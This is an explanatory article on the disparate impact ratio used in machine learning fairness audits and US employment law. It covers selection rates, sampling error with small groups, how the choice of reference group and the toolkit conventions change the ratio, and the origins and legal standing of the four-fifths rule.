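# The disparate impact ratio and how small groups distort it

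## Selection rates, protected groups and what a group fairness measure compares

The disparate impact ratio measures how unequal a selection process's outcomes are for two groups of people. It is the share of one group that receives a favourable decision divided by the share of the other group that does. If an employer hires 20% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the ratio is 0.5. US enforcement agencies have used the ratio since the 1970s to screen hiring procedures, usually treating a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. People who build or audit machine learning systems have since adopted it to check models.

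The disparate impact ratio is a group fairness measure. All such measures compute a statistic separately for each group, then compare the results. Understanding them takes a few terms from machine learning and statistics.

### Decisions, groups and selection rates

The systems discussed here make yes/no decisions, such as whether a bank approves a loan or whether résumé-screening software passes an application on to a recruiter. Often a model first gives each person a score, such as an estimated probability of repaying, and the organisation says yes to everyone above a cut-off. The disparate impact ratio depends only on the final decisions, so it makes no difference whether a manager, a written test or a model made them.

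The analyst must decide which of the two answers is favourable, which is easy for jobs and loans but harder in some other cases. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to study an early warning system of the kind colleges use to predict which students will finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact those who may not. A "positive" prediction there means that the student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student who is left off the advisers' list, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an advising slot. It is also unclear which prediction a student should want, because being flagged as at risk brings help to someone who needs it and stigma to someone who doesn't. Most fairness research codes the favourable decision as positive, and the definitions below do the same,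 but a reader needs to know which answer the analyst coded as 1 to interpret a fairness figure.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, that discrimination law restricts as a basis for decisions. A protected group is the set of people who share one value of that attribute. Other inputs to a model, such as postcode, browsing history and gaps in employment, often correlate with the attribute, so the model can pick up the same pattern and produce unequal results even when the attribute is removed. This is one reason to measure results for each group.

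The selection rate is the simplest such result:

selection rate = members of the group who receive the favourable decision ÷ all members of the group who were up for it

The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* uses an invented hiring data set as an example. A logistic regression model, a standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome, recommends hiring 66 of 444 women (14.9%), 148 of 654 men (22.6%) and 11 of 102 non-binary applicants (10.8%). These percentages are the groups' selection rates.

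### The table of outcomes

A selection rate describes decisions and is silent on whether they were correct. To judge correctness, an analyst needs the true outcome for each person as well, and sorts everyone in the group into a table with four cells, which machine learning researchers call a confusion matrix. For the women in the hiring example, the chapter's published rates and group sizes imply these counts:

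| Women | Prediction: hire | Prediction: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome: hire | 51 true positives | 18 false negatives | 69 |
| True outcome: reject | 15 false positives | 360 true negatives | 375 |
| Total | 66 | 378 | 444 |

Five rates come straight out of this table, and the same arithmetic for the other applicants allows a comparison.

| Rate | Calculation for the women | Women | Men | Non-binary |
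|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group with a positive prediction | 66 / 444 | 14.9% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| Base rate: share of the group whose true outcome is positive | 69 / 444 | 15.5% | 22.6% | 13.7% |
| True positive rate: share of the truly positive with a positive prediction | 51 / 69 | 73.9% | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| False positive rate: share of the truly negative with a positive prediction | 15 / 375 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
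| Precision: share of positive predictions that are correct | 51 / 66 | 77.3% | 81.1% | 81.8% |

The selection rate is the only one of the five that doesn't require the true outcome. This matters in practice because the true outcome is often missing or doubtful. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the hiring example, the "true outcome" is the hiring decision recorded in the data, which may differ from whether the person would have done the job well. If the recorded decisions were unfair, a model that reproduced them perfectly would still have a true positive rate of 100% in every group.

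The selection rate avoids this trouble, but *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source Python library Fairlearn, which measures fairness, warns that comparing predictions alone discards information. It cites the case of a company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The selection rates match, but the carelessly chosen group will contain more people who are unsuited to the work and will look worse in hindsight.

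### Three families of criteria

A four-cell table for each of two groups gives eight counts. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) expresses six popular group fairness measures as formulas in those counts and sorts them into three standard families.

- **Equal selection rates.** Each group should receive the favourable decision equally often, whatever the true outcomes. Researchers call this demographic parity, statistical parity or independence.
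- **Equal error rates.** Among people with the same true outcome, the system should make mistakes equally often in each group. The full version, equalised odds, asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates; a looser version called equal opportunity asks only for the true positive rates to match.
- **Equal meaning of a prediction.** A given prediction or score should come true equally often whichever group the person belongs to. For a yes/no prediction this includes equal precision.

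The disparate impact ratio measures departures from equal selection rates and does not cover the other two families of criteria. In the hiring example, the selection rate of non-binary applicants is less than half that of men. Their true positive rate is also lower, by about 17 percentage points, so suitable non-binary applicants are rejected more often than suitable men. Yet precision is almost the same for the two groups, so a recommendation to hire is about equally trustworthy for both. Someone could therefore cite one of these figures to call the model badly unfair and another to call it quite fair. When base rates differ between groups, as they do here, the criteria generally cannot all hold at once.

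### The measured rate and the underlying rate

So far, every rate has only counted what happened to certain people. Most users of a fairness measure also want to know how the system treats such people in general, including those who will apply next month.

The rate observed in a small sample can be far from the underlying rate. In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter written for American judges, Kaye and Stern (2025) report tossing a quarter in 50 batches of 10 tosses and counting the heads in each batch. The counts ranged from 2 to 10, and only 9 batches had exactly 5 heads. Someone who saw only one batch could have estimated the coin's rate of heads at anywhere from 20% to 100%, even though the coin stayed the same.

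The gap between the rate in a batch and the rate the coin would show over endless tosses is sampling error. Its typical size, the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the underlying rate and n the number of tosses. For a fair coin this is about 16 percentage points with 10 tosses and 1.6 points with 1,000. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many tosses cut the error only tenfold.

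A model that applies fixed rules makes no random choices, but chance still affects who applies. If a different 102 non-binary people had applied, with a similar mix of experience and test scores, the model might have recommended 7 of them, or 16.

A claim about the system covers more than these particular 102 people, so it is subject to sampling error. There is no sampling error if the only question is what happened to those people, 11 of whom got a yes. Kaye and Stern illustrate the difference with a small experiment in which firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and never declared a false match. That result doesn't mean the examiners can't err. If the experiment is treated as one draw from an endless series of similar experiments, an underlying error rate as high as 6.5% would still produce no false matches about 5% of the time.

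This reasoning assumes that the people in the data resemble a random sample of the people the system will face, which isn't always true. If most of last spring's applicants came through one university's careers fair, their selection rate may be a poor guide to anyone else's. Formulas for sampling error won't reveal this problem, and collecting data on more applicants from the same fair won't fix it.

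### Confidence intervals, null hypotheses and power

Three tools from statistics deal with sampling error.

A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate, computed by a method designed to capture the underlying rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. With large samples, the common method is to go two standard errors either way. If a coin lands heads 532 times in 1,000 tosses, that gives an interval from about 50% to 56%. This method is unreliable for 7 heads in 10 tosses, where an exact calculation gives roughly 35% to 93%. The hiring data include a similarly small group of 22 non-binary applicants with the top test score. The model recommended 5 of them, a selection rate of 23%, and the same exact method gives an interval from 8% to 45%.

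The 95% means that, over many samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the underlying rate. People often misread it as the probability that the underlying rate lies inside one particular interval, or as the share of future samples whose rates would fall there. Kaye and Stern cite several court opinions that misinterpret these intervals.

A null hypothesis is the assumption that only chance is at work. For a coin, this means that heads and tails are equally likely, and for a fairness check, that two groups have the same underlying selection rate. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. For 532 heads in 1,000 tosses it is 4.6%, counting equally lopsided results in both directions. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, a threshold set by convention. Because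 the calculation assumes that the coin is fair, the 4.6% is not the probability that it is fair.

The 1968 trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock shows how much the number of people matters. The clerk of the court had drawn up a panel of 350 potential jurors, of whom 102 were women. Under the null hypothesis of a random draw from a population that is half female, the expected number was 175. The p-value is around four in a quadrillion, so chance is not a serious explanation. In a panel of 10 with 3 women, the share of women would be nearly the same, 30% against 29%, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

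Power is the probability that a test will detect a disparity of a given size when the disparity exists. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. With 10 tosses, an exact test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair only after 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads. This coin produces one of those results about 5% of the time, so the test would miss the bias about 19 times in 20. With 1,000 tosses, it would almost never miss the bias. A test that finds no disparity may therefore mean that none exists or that the sample was too small to detect it. Kaye and Stern recommend calling such a result inconclusive rather than negative when power is low.

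### Where group size goes missing

The disparate impact ratio does not reflect the size of the groups. If 2 of 10 people are selected from one group and 4 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if 2,000 of 10,000 are selected from one and 4,000 of 10,000 from the other. Each group's size is the denominator of its selection rate, but the ratio depends only on the rates. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of comparing a fairness measure with a fixed threshold because it treats a group of 10 exactly like a group of 10,000.

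The disparate impact ratio uses group size only to calculate the two selection rates, dividing the number of people selected from each group by the number in that group. This is appropriate, because a small group has as much claim to equal treatment as a large one. But it leaves open how a small group can make the ratio misleading, and in which direction.

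## How the ratio is computed, and how its value depends on the choices made

In the formula for the disparate impact ratio, the group in the denominator is the reference group:

disparate impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ reference group's selection rate

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, use the example of a benefit that 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive. The ratio is 67/90, or 0.74, with white applicants as the reference group, and 90/67, or 1.34, with Black applicants as the reference group. A ratio of 1 means that the two rates are equal, and 0 means that nobody in the non-reference group received the benefit. The ratio has no upper limit. Employment specialists call it the adverse impact ratio, and the term in New York City's hiring rules is impact ratio.

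Feldman, Friedler and colleagues brought the ratio into machine learning as a formal criterion in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), which they presented at a data mining conference in 2015. They take their threshold from US employment enforcement and define a data set as having disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or lower. This definition covers only the decisions in the data set and leaves out statistical significance. A second definition in the same paper requires the ratio to be strictly below 0.8, so the two give different results when the ratio is exactly 0.8. The paper credits Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini with studying the 80% rule earlier, as one of a larger class of measures.

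Feldman and colleagues added a link between the ratio and prediction. Suppose someone sees only the decisions in the example above and has to guess each applicant's race. The natural strategy is to guess "white" for every yes and "Black" for every no. This is wrong for 67% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white ones, an average error of 38.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If p is the group's selection rate and q the reference group's, the average error is (1 + p − q)/2. A ratio of 0.8 or lower means that q is at least 1.25p, so the average error is at most 1/2 − p/8.

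This limit lets people check a data set before training a model on it. If no algorithm can guess people's group from their other attributes with an error at or below the limit, then no model that uses only those attributes can produce a ratio of 0.8 or below. The check is less useful when few people are selected. At a selection rate of 1.5%, the limit is 49.8%, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% error of random guessing.

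### The reference group

With two groups, the only question is which one goes in the denominator. With three or more there are several reasonable answers. The invented hiring data from *Group Fairness Metrics*, in which the model recommends 14.9% of women, 22.6% of men and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, give these ratios:

| Denominator | Women | Non-binary applicants | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's selection rate | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1 |
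| Women's selection rate | 1 | 0.73 | 1.52 |
| Rate of everyone outside the group | 0.71 | 0.55 | 1.60 |
| Rate of all applicants together | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.21 |

The first row covers two rules that give the same result here. An analyst can name men as the reference group in advance or use whichever group has the highest rate, as the US enforcement guidelines do. If women had a higher rate than men next year, men would stay in the denominator under the first rule, but women would replace them under the second. Feldman and colleagues name a "default" group, usually the majority, and compare every other group with it.

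The last row uses a variant that Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists as the elift ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the overall rate. This brings the ratio for women to 0.79, just below the 0.8 line, because women are 37% of all applicants and so pull the overall rate towards their own. The effect is stronger for larger groups. Suppose a group makes up 90% of applicants and has a selection rate of 20%, while everyone else has a rate of 40%. The overall rate is then 22%, which gives the group a ratio of 0.91, compared with 0.5 when its rate is divided by that of everyone else.

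Another option is to divide the smallest rate by the largest and report one number for the whole system, here 0.48. This ratio cannot exceed 1, and it doesn't show which groups have the smallest and largest rates. It is also statistically biased when there are many groups.

For ten groups, comparing every pair takes 45 ratios, comparing each group with everyone else takes 10, and comparing each with one reference group takes 9. Žliobaitė recommends reporting the worst result as the final score, based on conversations with legal experts. She mentions an average weighted by group size as an alternative, but in the hiring data this would give the 102 non-binary applicants little influence on the result.

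### What goes into the rates

The ratio can describe a model's predictions or the outcomes recorded in the data. In the hiring data, both favour men. The recorded decisions give ratios to men of 0.69 for women and 0.61 for non-binary applicants, and the model's predictions give 0.66 and 0.48. So the model roughly reproduces the existing gap for women but widens it for non-binary applicants. It recommends 11 non-binary applicants, while the data record 14 hires.

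For the same group, the ratio can be above 1 when computed on predictions and below 1 when computed on true labels. Fairlearn's user guide has a toy example with 18 people in three groups. Group a has the highest rate of positive predictions, 75% against 50% for each of the others, but the lowest rate of positive labels, 50% against 83% for group b. With b as the reference group, the ratio for a is 1.5 on predictions and 0.6 on labels.

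Survey weights can also change the ratio. Analysts often weight each survey respondent by the number of people or households that respondent represents. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) uses household weights from the American Community Survey. The selection rate is then the total weight of the selected respondents divided by the total weight of the group. Suppose 4 of 10 respondents in a group qualify for a flat, and each of the 4 represents 50 households, while each of the other 6 represents 100. The unweighted rate is 40%, and the weighted rate is 200/800, or 25%. If the reference rate is 50%, weighting lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.5.

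Survey weights make a sample better represent the population, but some machine learning methods use weights to make data look fair. Feldman and colleagues describe earlier work that adjusts the weights of training examples for this purpose. A ratio computed with those weights describes the adjusted data and may differ greatly from the ratio in applicants' actual outcomes.

An analyst who has records from many jobs must also decide whether to pool them. Suppose one job has 80 male and 20 female applicants and selects 50% of each group, while another has 20 male and 80 female applicants and selects 10% of each group. Men and women have equal selection rates at each job, but the pooled rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43. A well-known real case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where women had a lower overall admission rate largely because they applied to more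 competitive departments. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) handles this by reporting both a pooled ratio for each occupational group and the share of individual positions that show adverse impact.

Finally, the ratio is undefined when the reference group's selection rate is zero. If the other group's rate is also zero, the groups fared equally; otherwise, the other group did better. Software still has to return something in these cases, and the result can be misleading.

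### Three toolkits compared

AIF360, an open-source toolkit that IBM first released, Fairlearn and Amazon SageMaker Clarify all offer the ratio. Their documentation describes three different calculations.

AIF360 divides the rate of an "unprivileged" group by the rate of a "privileged" group that the user names. If men are the privileged group in the hiring data, women and non-binary applicants together form the unprivileged group, and the ratio is 0.62. Fairlearn divides the smallest group rate by the largest and gives 0.48 for the same predictions. A user who reports only "the disparate impact ratio" could mean either number. Fairlearn can also compare each group's rate with the overall rate.

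| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | SageMaker Clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Unprivileged ÷ named privileged group | Smallest ÷ largest selection rate | "Facet d" ÷ "facet a" |
| Can exceed 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decisions used | Predictions, or true labels if the user supplies no predictions | Predictions | Predictions |
| Sample weights | Optional | Optional | None in the formula |
| Zero denominator | 0 with a warning by default; the user can choose 0 or 1 | No stated rule | No stated rule |

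By default, AIF360 returns 0 when the denominator, the privileged group's rate, is zero. If 3 of 20 people in the unprivileged group get a loan and nobody in the privileged group does, the result is the same as when the unprivileged group gets nothing. The result is also 0 when nobody in either group gets a loan, a case that Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) treat as perfect equality in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. With Fairlearn's method, the denominator can be zero only when every group's rate is zero.

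AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)*, a documentation page for Clarify, gives the example of a model that grants loans to 60% of middle-aged applicants and 50% of other ages, and writes the ratio as .5/.6 = 0.8. The quotient is 0.83, which is above the usual threshold of 0.8. Rounding to one decimal place can hide which side of the threshold a value falls on, since 0.76 and 0.84 both become 0.8. Readers may also misread AWS's term "positive bias", which refers to ratios below 1 and means that the bias favours facet a, the group in the denominator. Clarify uses separate metrics to compare the labels in the training data. According to a notice on AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)*, AWS closed the service to new customers on June 30, 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers can still use it.

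### Selective processes get lower ratios

Even when everyone agrees on the groups and the data, the ratio depends heavily on how selective the process is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer who hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the first employer falls below 0.8. Yet to match the white rate, the first employer would have to hire 5 more of every 1,000 Black applicants, and the second 170 more. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the more selective process is the more serious threat to equal opportunity.

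The ratio falls below 0.8 when a group's rate is more than a fifth lower than the reference rate. That takes a gap of more than 18 percentage points when the reference rate is 90%, and more than 0.4 points when it is 2%.

The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on where someone sets the cut-off score. Suppose two groups' scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. Nothing about the scores changes between the rows of this table:

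| Selection rate, reference group | Selection rate, other group | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 | 15.0 |
| 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 19.1 |
| 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 | 9.2 |
| 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 | 1.7 |

As the cut-off rises, the ratio keeps falling, while the percentage-point gap between the groups' selection rates first grows and then shrinks. An employer could set a low cut-off at the screening stage to pass the four-fifths rule, then rank the remaining candidates by the same scores. Raghavan and Kim warn that an early stage that passes such a test can hide unequal effects at later stages.

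### Counting selections or rejections

The ratio also changes with the outcome the analyst counts. If a company keeps 80% of its older employees and 90% of its younger ones in a round of layoffs, the retention ratio is 0.89, which is above 0.8. But the company has laid off 20% of its older employees and 10% of its younger ones, so older employees are twice as likely to be laid off.

Housing cases usually start from the harmful outcome, such as the share of families that a landlord's policy excludes. The rule of thumb there is a rejection ratio of 1.25 or more. Since 1.25 is 1/0.8, this looks like the four-fifths rule turned upside down, but *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* points out that the two ratios are not reciprocals. With a selection ratio r and a reference selection rate q, the rejection ratio is

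(1 − rq) / (1 − q)

The two benchmarks agree exactly only when the reference group's selection rate is 5/9, or about 56%. The rejection test is stricter above that rate, and the selection test is stricter below it. The two tests give opposite results for each of Raghavan and Kim's two employers. The employer that hires 2% and 1.5% fails the selection test but passes the rejection test, because it rejects 98% and 98.5%, a ratio of 1.01. The employer that hires 90% and 73% passes the selection test but fails the rejection test, because it rejects 10% and 27%, a ratio of 2.7.

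Neither the statistical parity difference nor the odds ratio has this problem. In the layoff example, the difference is 10 points either way. The odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome, meaning the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. The odds of staying are 4 to 1 for older employees and 9 to 1 for younger ones, so the odds ratio is 0.44 for staying and its reciprocal, 2.25, for leaving. But an odds ratio of 0.44 is harder to understand than "89% as likely to stay", and people often misread it as "44% as likely to stay".

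### Ratios or differences

Žliobaitė advises against using ratios at all. She generated data sets of 10,000 people with a known amount of discrimination, varied the size of the protected group and the share of positive decisions, and averaged each measure over 100 runs. When positive decisions were rare, the ratios indicated heavy discrimination in data that contained almost none. She also objects to their lopsided scale, which runs from 0 to 1 when the protected group does worse and from 1 to infinity when it does better.

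The plain difference also did poorly when groups or outcomes were very unbalanced. If 90% of people are in the protected group and 90% of all decisions are positive, the worst possible discrimination produces a gap of only 11 points. Žliobaitė therefore prefers a normalised difference, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible with the same number of positive decisions. In the hiring data, men's selection rate is 8.5 points higher than that of all other applicants. If all 225 recommendations had gone to men, the gap would have been 34.4 points, so the normalised difference is 0.25.

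This result follows partly from how her simulation defines discrimination. It defines 50% discrimination as a data set in which half the people are sorted so that the favoured group ranks first, which is very close to what the normalised difference measures. Someone who cares about relative chances would define the amount of discrimination differently and could rank the measures differently too.

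Yeh and colleagues make the opposite recommendation. Their example is a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. A one-point difference sounds negligible, but Black defendants are twice as likely to suffer the error. They also prove a simple relationship between the two measures, where the ratio is the smaller rate over the larger:

1 − ratio = difference ÷ larger rate

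In the 67% and 90% example, both sides equal 0.26. Because the larger rate is at most 1, a ratio of at least 0.8 guarantees a gap of no more than 20 points. A small gap does not guarantee a high ratio, since a gap of one point is compatible with almost any ratio. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams why their papers had used differences, and all five said they had followed earlier work.

Yeh and colleagues worked mainly with error rates. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, show that the ratio of two error rates is unstable when both are near zero, because a tiny change in either can then change the ratio a lot. They also compare five face recognition systems. On Asian faces, one system had a true positive rate of 65.0% for women and 79.8% for men, and another had 90.0% and 96.8%. The second system looks fairer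 by the difference between the rates (6.8 points against 14.8) but less fair by the ratio of error rates (3.1 against 1.7). Dividing the women's true positive rate by the men's makes the second system look fairer again, at 0.93 against 0.81.

Epidemiologists have used the same calculation for decades under the name risk ratio. They divide the share of people who fall ill after some exposure by the share who fall ill without it. One practical argument for using the ratio is that their methods for computing confidence intervals and adjusting for factors such as age also work for selection rates.

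Yeh and colleagues prefer the ratio when there is no specific reason to use the difference, but they recommend reporting both. Publishing the selection rates themselves is better still, because readers can't work out the difference or the rejection ratio from the ratio alone. With selection rates of 67% and 90%, they can compute the ratio of 0.74, the difference of 23 percentage points and the rejection ratio of 3.3.

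## Where the 0.8 threshold comes from and what standing it has

The 0.8 threshold comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many employers at the time gave applicants written tests, and it was unclear whether a test was lawful if far fewer Black than white applicants passed but nobody had meant it to discriminate.

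In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Court ruled this way even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. After that, an employer could be liable if a neutral requirement fell more heavily on one group, unless the requirement was related to the job. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact. Government agencies then had to decide how large a difference in selection rates was worth pursuing.

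### From California to the federal guidelines

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to California guidance from 1972, the earliest version Watkins and Chen found. They could not find an official explanation for the choice of four-fifths. The best evidence is an anecdotal account of a meeting of the state's technical advisory committee (TACT). Some of the people involved wanted the line at 70% and others at 90%, so they settled on 80%. They also wanted a statistical test as the first step, but the state consultants who had to enforce the guidance could not realistically run one. The committee therefore put the simple ratio first, and a test for statistical significance was needed only if an employer fell below 80%.

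Nobody seems to have calculated the 0.8 threshold from anything. The California version also kept a significance test as a backup for employers who failed the 0.8 check.

The earliest federal document that Watkins and Chen found is a 1974 memo from the Labor Department office that supervised government contractors, which used the ratio as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Federal agencies were then working from two sets of guidelines on hiring tests. In August 1978 four agencies replaced both with the joint *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, which enforces Title VII), the Civil Service Commission, the Justice Department and the Labor Department. The agencies had practical reasons to want a quick check. Estimates of the EEOC's caseload ran as high as 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke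 in a 1978 interview about the need to prioritise.

Under the Guidelines, a hiring procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with a study showing that it predicts or measures something the job requires. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact doesn't need a study. Raghavan and Kim point out that validation was complex and costly, so employers had a strong incentive to keep their ratios at 0.8 or higher.

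### The provision, clause by clause

The four-fifths rule is in section 4D of the Guidelines, which the EEOC (1978) codified as 29 CFR 1607.4(D). Only the first of the section's five sentences contains the four-fifths figure.

That first sentence compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest, the agencies will "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact, and if it is more than four-fifths, they generally will not. The wording does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.8. The agencies later addressed this case with an example in which an employer hires 60% of white, 51% of Black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three groups have ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the agencies counted only the American Indian figure as a sign of adverse impact.

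Under the second sentence, a smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. The ratio does not reflect this discouragement, because selection rates count only people who applied. If an employer's reputation puts off all but the most determined women, the few who apply may be hired at the same rate as men.

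Under the third sentence, a ratio below 0.8 may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. For example, an outreach campaign that brings in many inexperienced applicants from one group will lower that group's selection rate, and applying the ratio strictly would penalise the employer for the campaign.

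The fourth sentence covers an employer whose figures indicate adverse impact but are too small to be reliable. The agencies may then consider evidence from a longer period, or from other places that used the procedure in the same way in similar circumstances. Both give a larger sample, but the job, the test or the mix of applicants may change over the longer period, and another employer's applicants may be different.

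The last sentence is about employers who keep no records. If such an employer also has fewer members of a group in a job than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

The preceding section, 4C, determines which decisions go into the rates. The agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, which they call the "bottom line". If the whole process shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine its individual steps. A written test that favours men can therefore go unexamined if a later interview favours women by enough to cancel it out. One exception is requirements that courts or agencies have already found unrelated to similar jobs, such as some height and weight limits.

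### The agencies' small-numbers examples

In March 1979 the EEOC and four other agencies published *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation*, a set of 90 questions and answers about the Guidelines, and they added three more in 1980. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* give two examples of a ratio below 0.8 that the agencies would not act on.

In the first example, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The selection rates are 15% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.67. The agencies considered four hires too few to establish adverse impact and would not ask for a validity study without further evidence, such as selection rates over a longer period.

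The arithmetic supports them. If the employer had drawn four of the 30 names at random, one woman or none would have come up about 59% of the time. No split of four hires could have satisfied the four-fifths rule. The closest is one woman and three men, which gives a women's rate of 10% and a men's rate of 15%, for a ratio of 0.67. With two women and two men, the women's rate is 20% and the men's 10%, so the men's ratio is 0.5. The remaining splits are more lopsided.

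Using data from a longer period may not help for many years. If the employer repeated this round every year with identical numbers, the difference between the two rates would first be significant at the usual 5% level in a standard test after 27 years.

In the second example, the employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The hiring rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would be 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies drew a general test from this, that it is usually inappropriate to demand a validity study or take enforcement action if changing one hire would give the disadvantaged group the higher rate. Chance could easily explain this gap too, since 19 random picks from these 100 applicants would include three or fewer Black applicants about 44% of the time.

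The swap test is simple enough to do in one's head, but it only identifies very small samples. With numbers ten times larger, 160 of 800 and 30 of 200, one swap barely changes the ratio, but the difference between the two groups' rates still isn't significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 11%.

In a third example, the agencies would find an adverse impact even though the ratio is well above 0.8. Suppose national statistics show that rejecting everyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and a national sample is large enough to rule out chance.

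The *Questions & Answers* also explain why the agencies preferred a ratio to a significance test. When few people are selected, a test often fails to confirm even a large real difference. This low power is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it fits awkwardly with the first two examples, where the agencies disregarded the ratio because few people were selected. For large numbers, they recommended calculating statistical significance even if the ratio is above 0.8. The ratio is therefore left to decide by itself mainly in a middle range, where there are too many hires for one swap to matter and too few for a test to be dependable. The agencies didn't say where this range begins or ends.

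The *Questions & Answers* also do not require employers to calculate impact for groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant workforce or applicants, or for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

### The ratio in court

The agencies described the four-fifths threshold as a "rule of thumb" and wrote that they did not intend it as a legal definition, and courts have mostly treated it that way.

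A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. First, the person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less disparate impact. A selection ratio matters only at the first step, which lawyers call the prima facie case. Even a ratio of 0.3 doesn't show that an employer has broken the law, because the employer may have a good defence.

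At that first step, courts can consider the four-fifths rule but don't have to follow it. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court's lead opinion noted technical criticisms of the rule and said it "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court called the rule a helpful benchmark in some circumstances but warned courts not to treat it as generally decisive.

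Decisions cited by Raghavan and Kim show that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. In a 2012 case against Buffalo, a ratio below 0.8 helped to establish a prima facie case. In cases about the fire departments of Providence and St. Paul, where samples were small, a low ratio was not enough. In several cases, including *Jones*, a ratio above 0.8 did not clear the employer.

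Courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the 0.8 threshold. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court described the prima facie case as essentially a threshold showing of "a significant statistical disparity". Raghavan and Kim explain why with two imaginary firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. The first has 100 applicants of each sex and the second 10. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men instead. They call the disparity clearly more meaningful at the first firm. That comparison is right, but even the first firm's p-value is about 10%, so a court using the usual 5% cut-off would not find the difference significant.

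Some courts also ask whether a statistically significant difference is large enough to matter in practice, and they may consider the four-fifths ratio among other measures. The ratio is probably best suited to this question, since it measures the size of a gap but not how reliable the figure is.

A court may have to decide which population to use for comparison before anyone can calculate a ratio or run a test. Watkins and Chen give the example of the share of women among firefighters who serve Brooklyn, which could be compared with the share of women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Some claims have failed because the comparison group was too broad.

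The rule has even less standing outside hiring. Watkins and Chen found no mention of it in the disparate impact provisions of the federal fair lending regulations. The Justice Department warned in its manual on discrimination in federally funded programmes that the rule doesn't suit every type of disparity, even in employment. A bank that reports a ratio above 0.8 for its loan model is using a standard from employment law.

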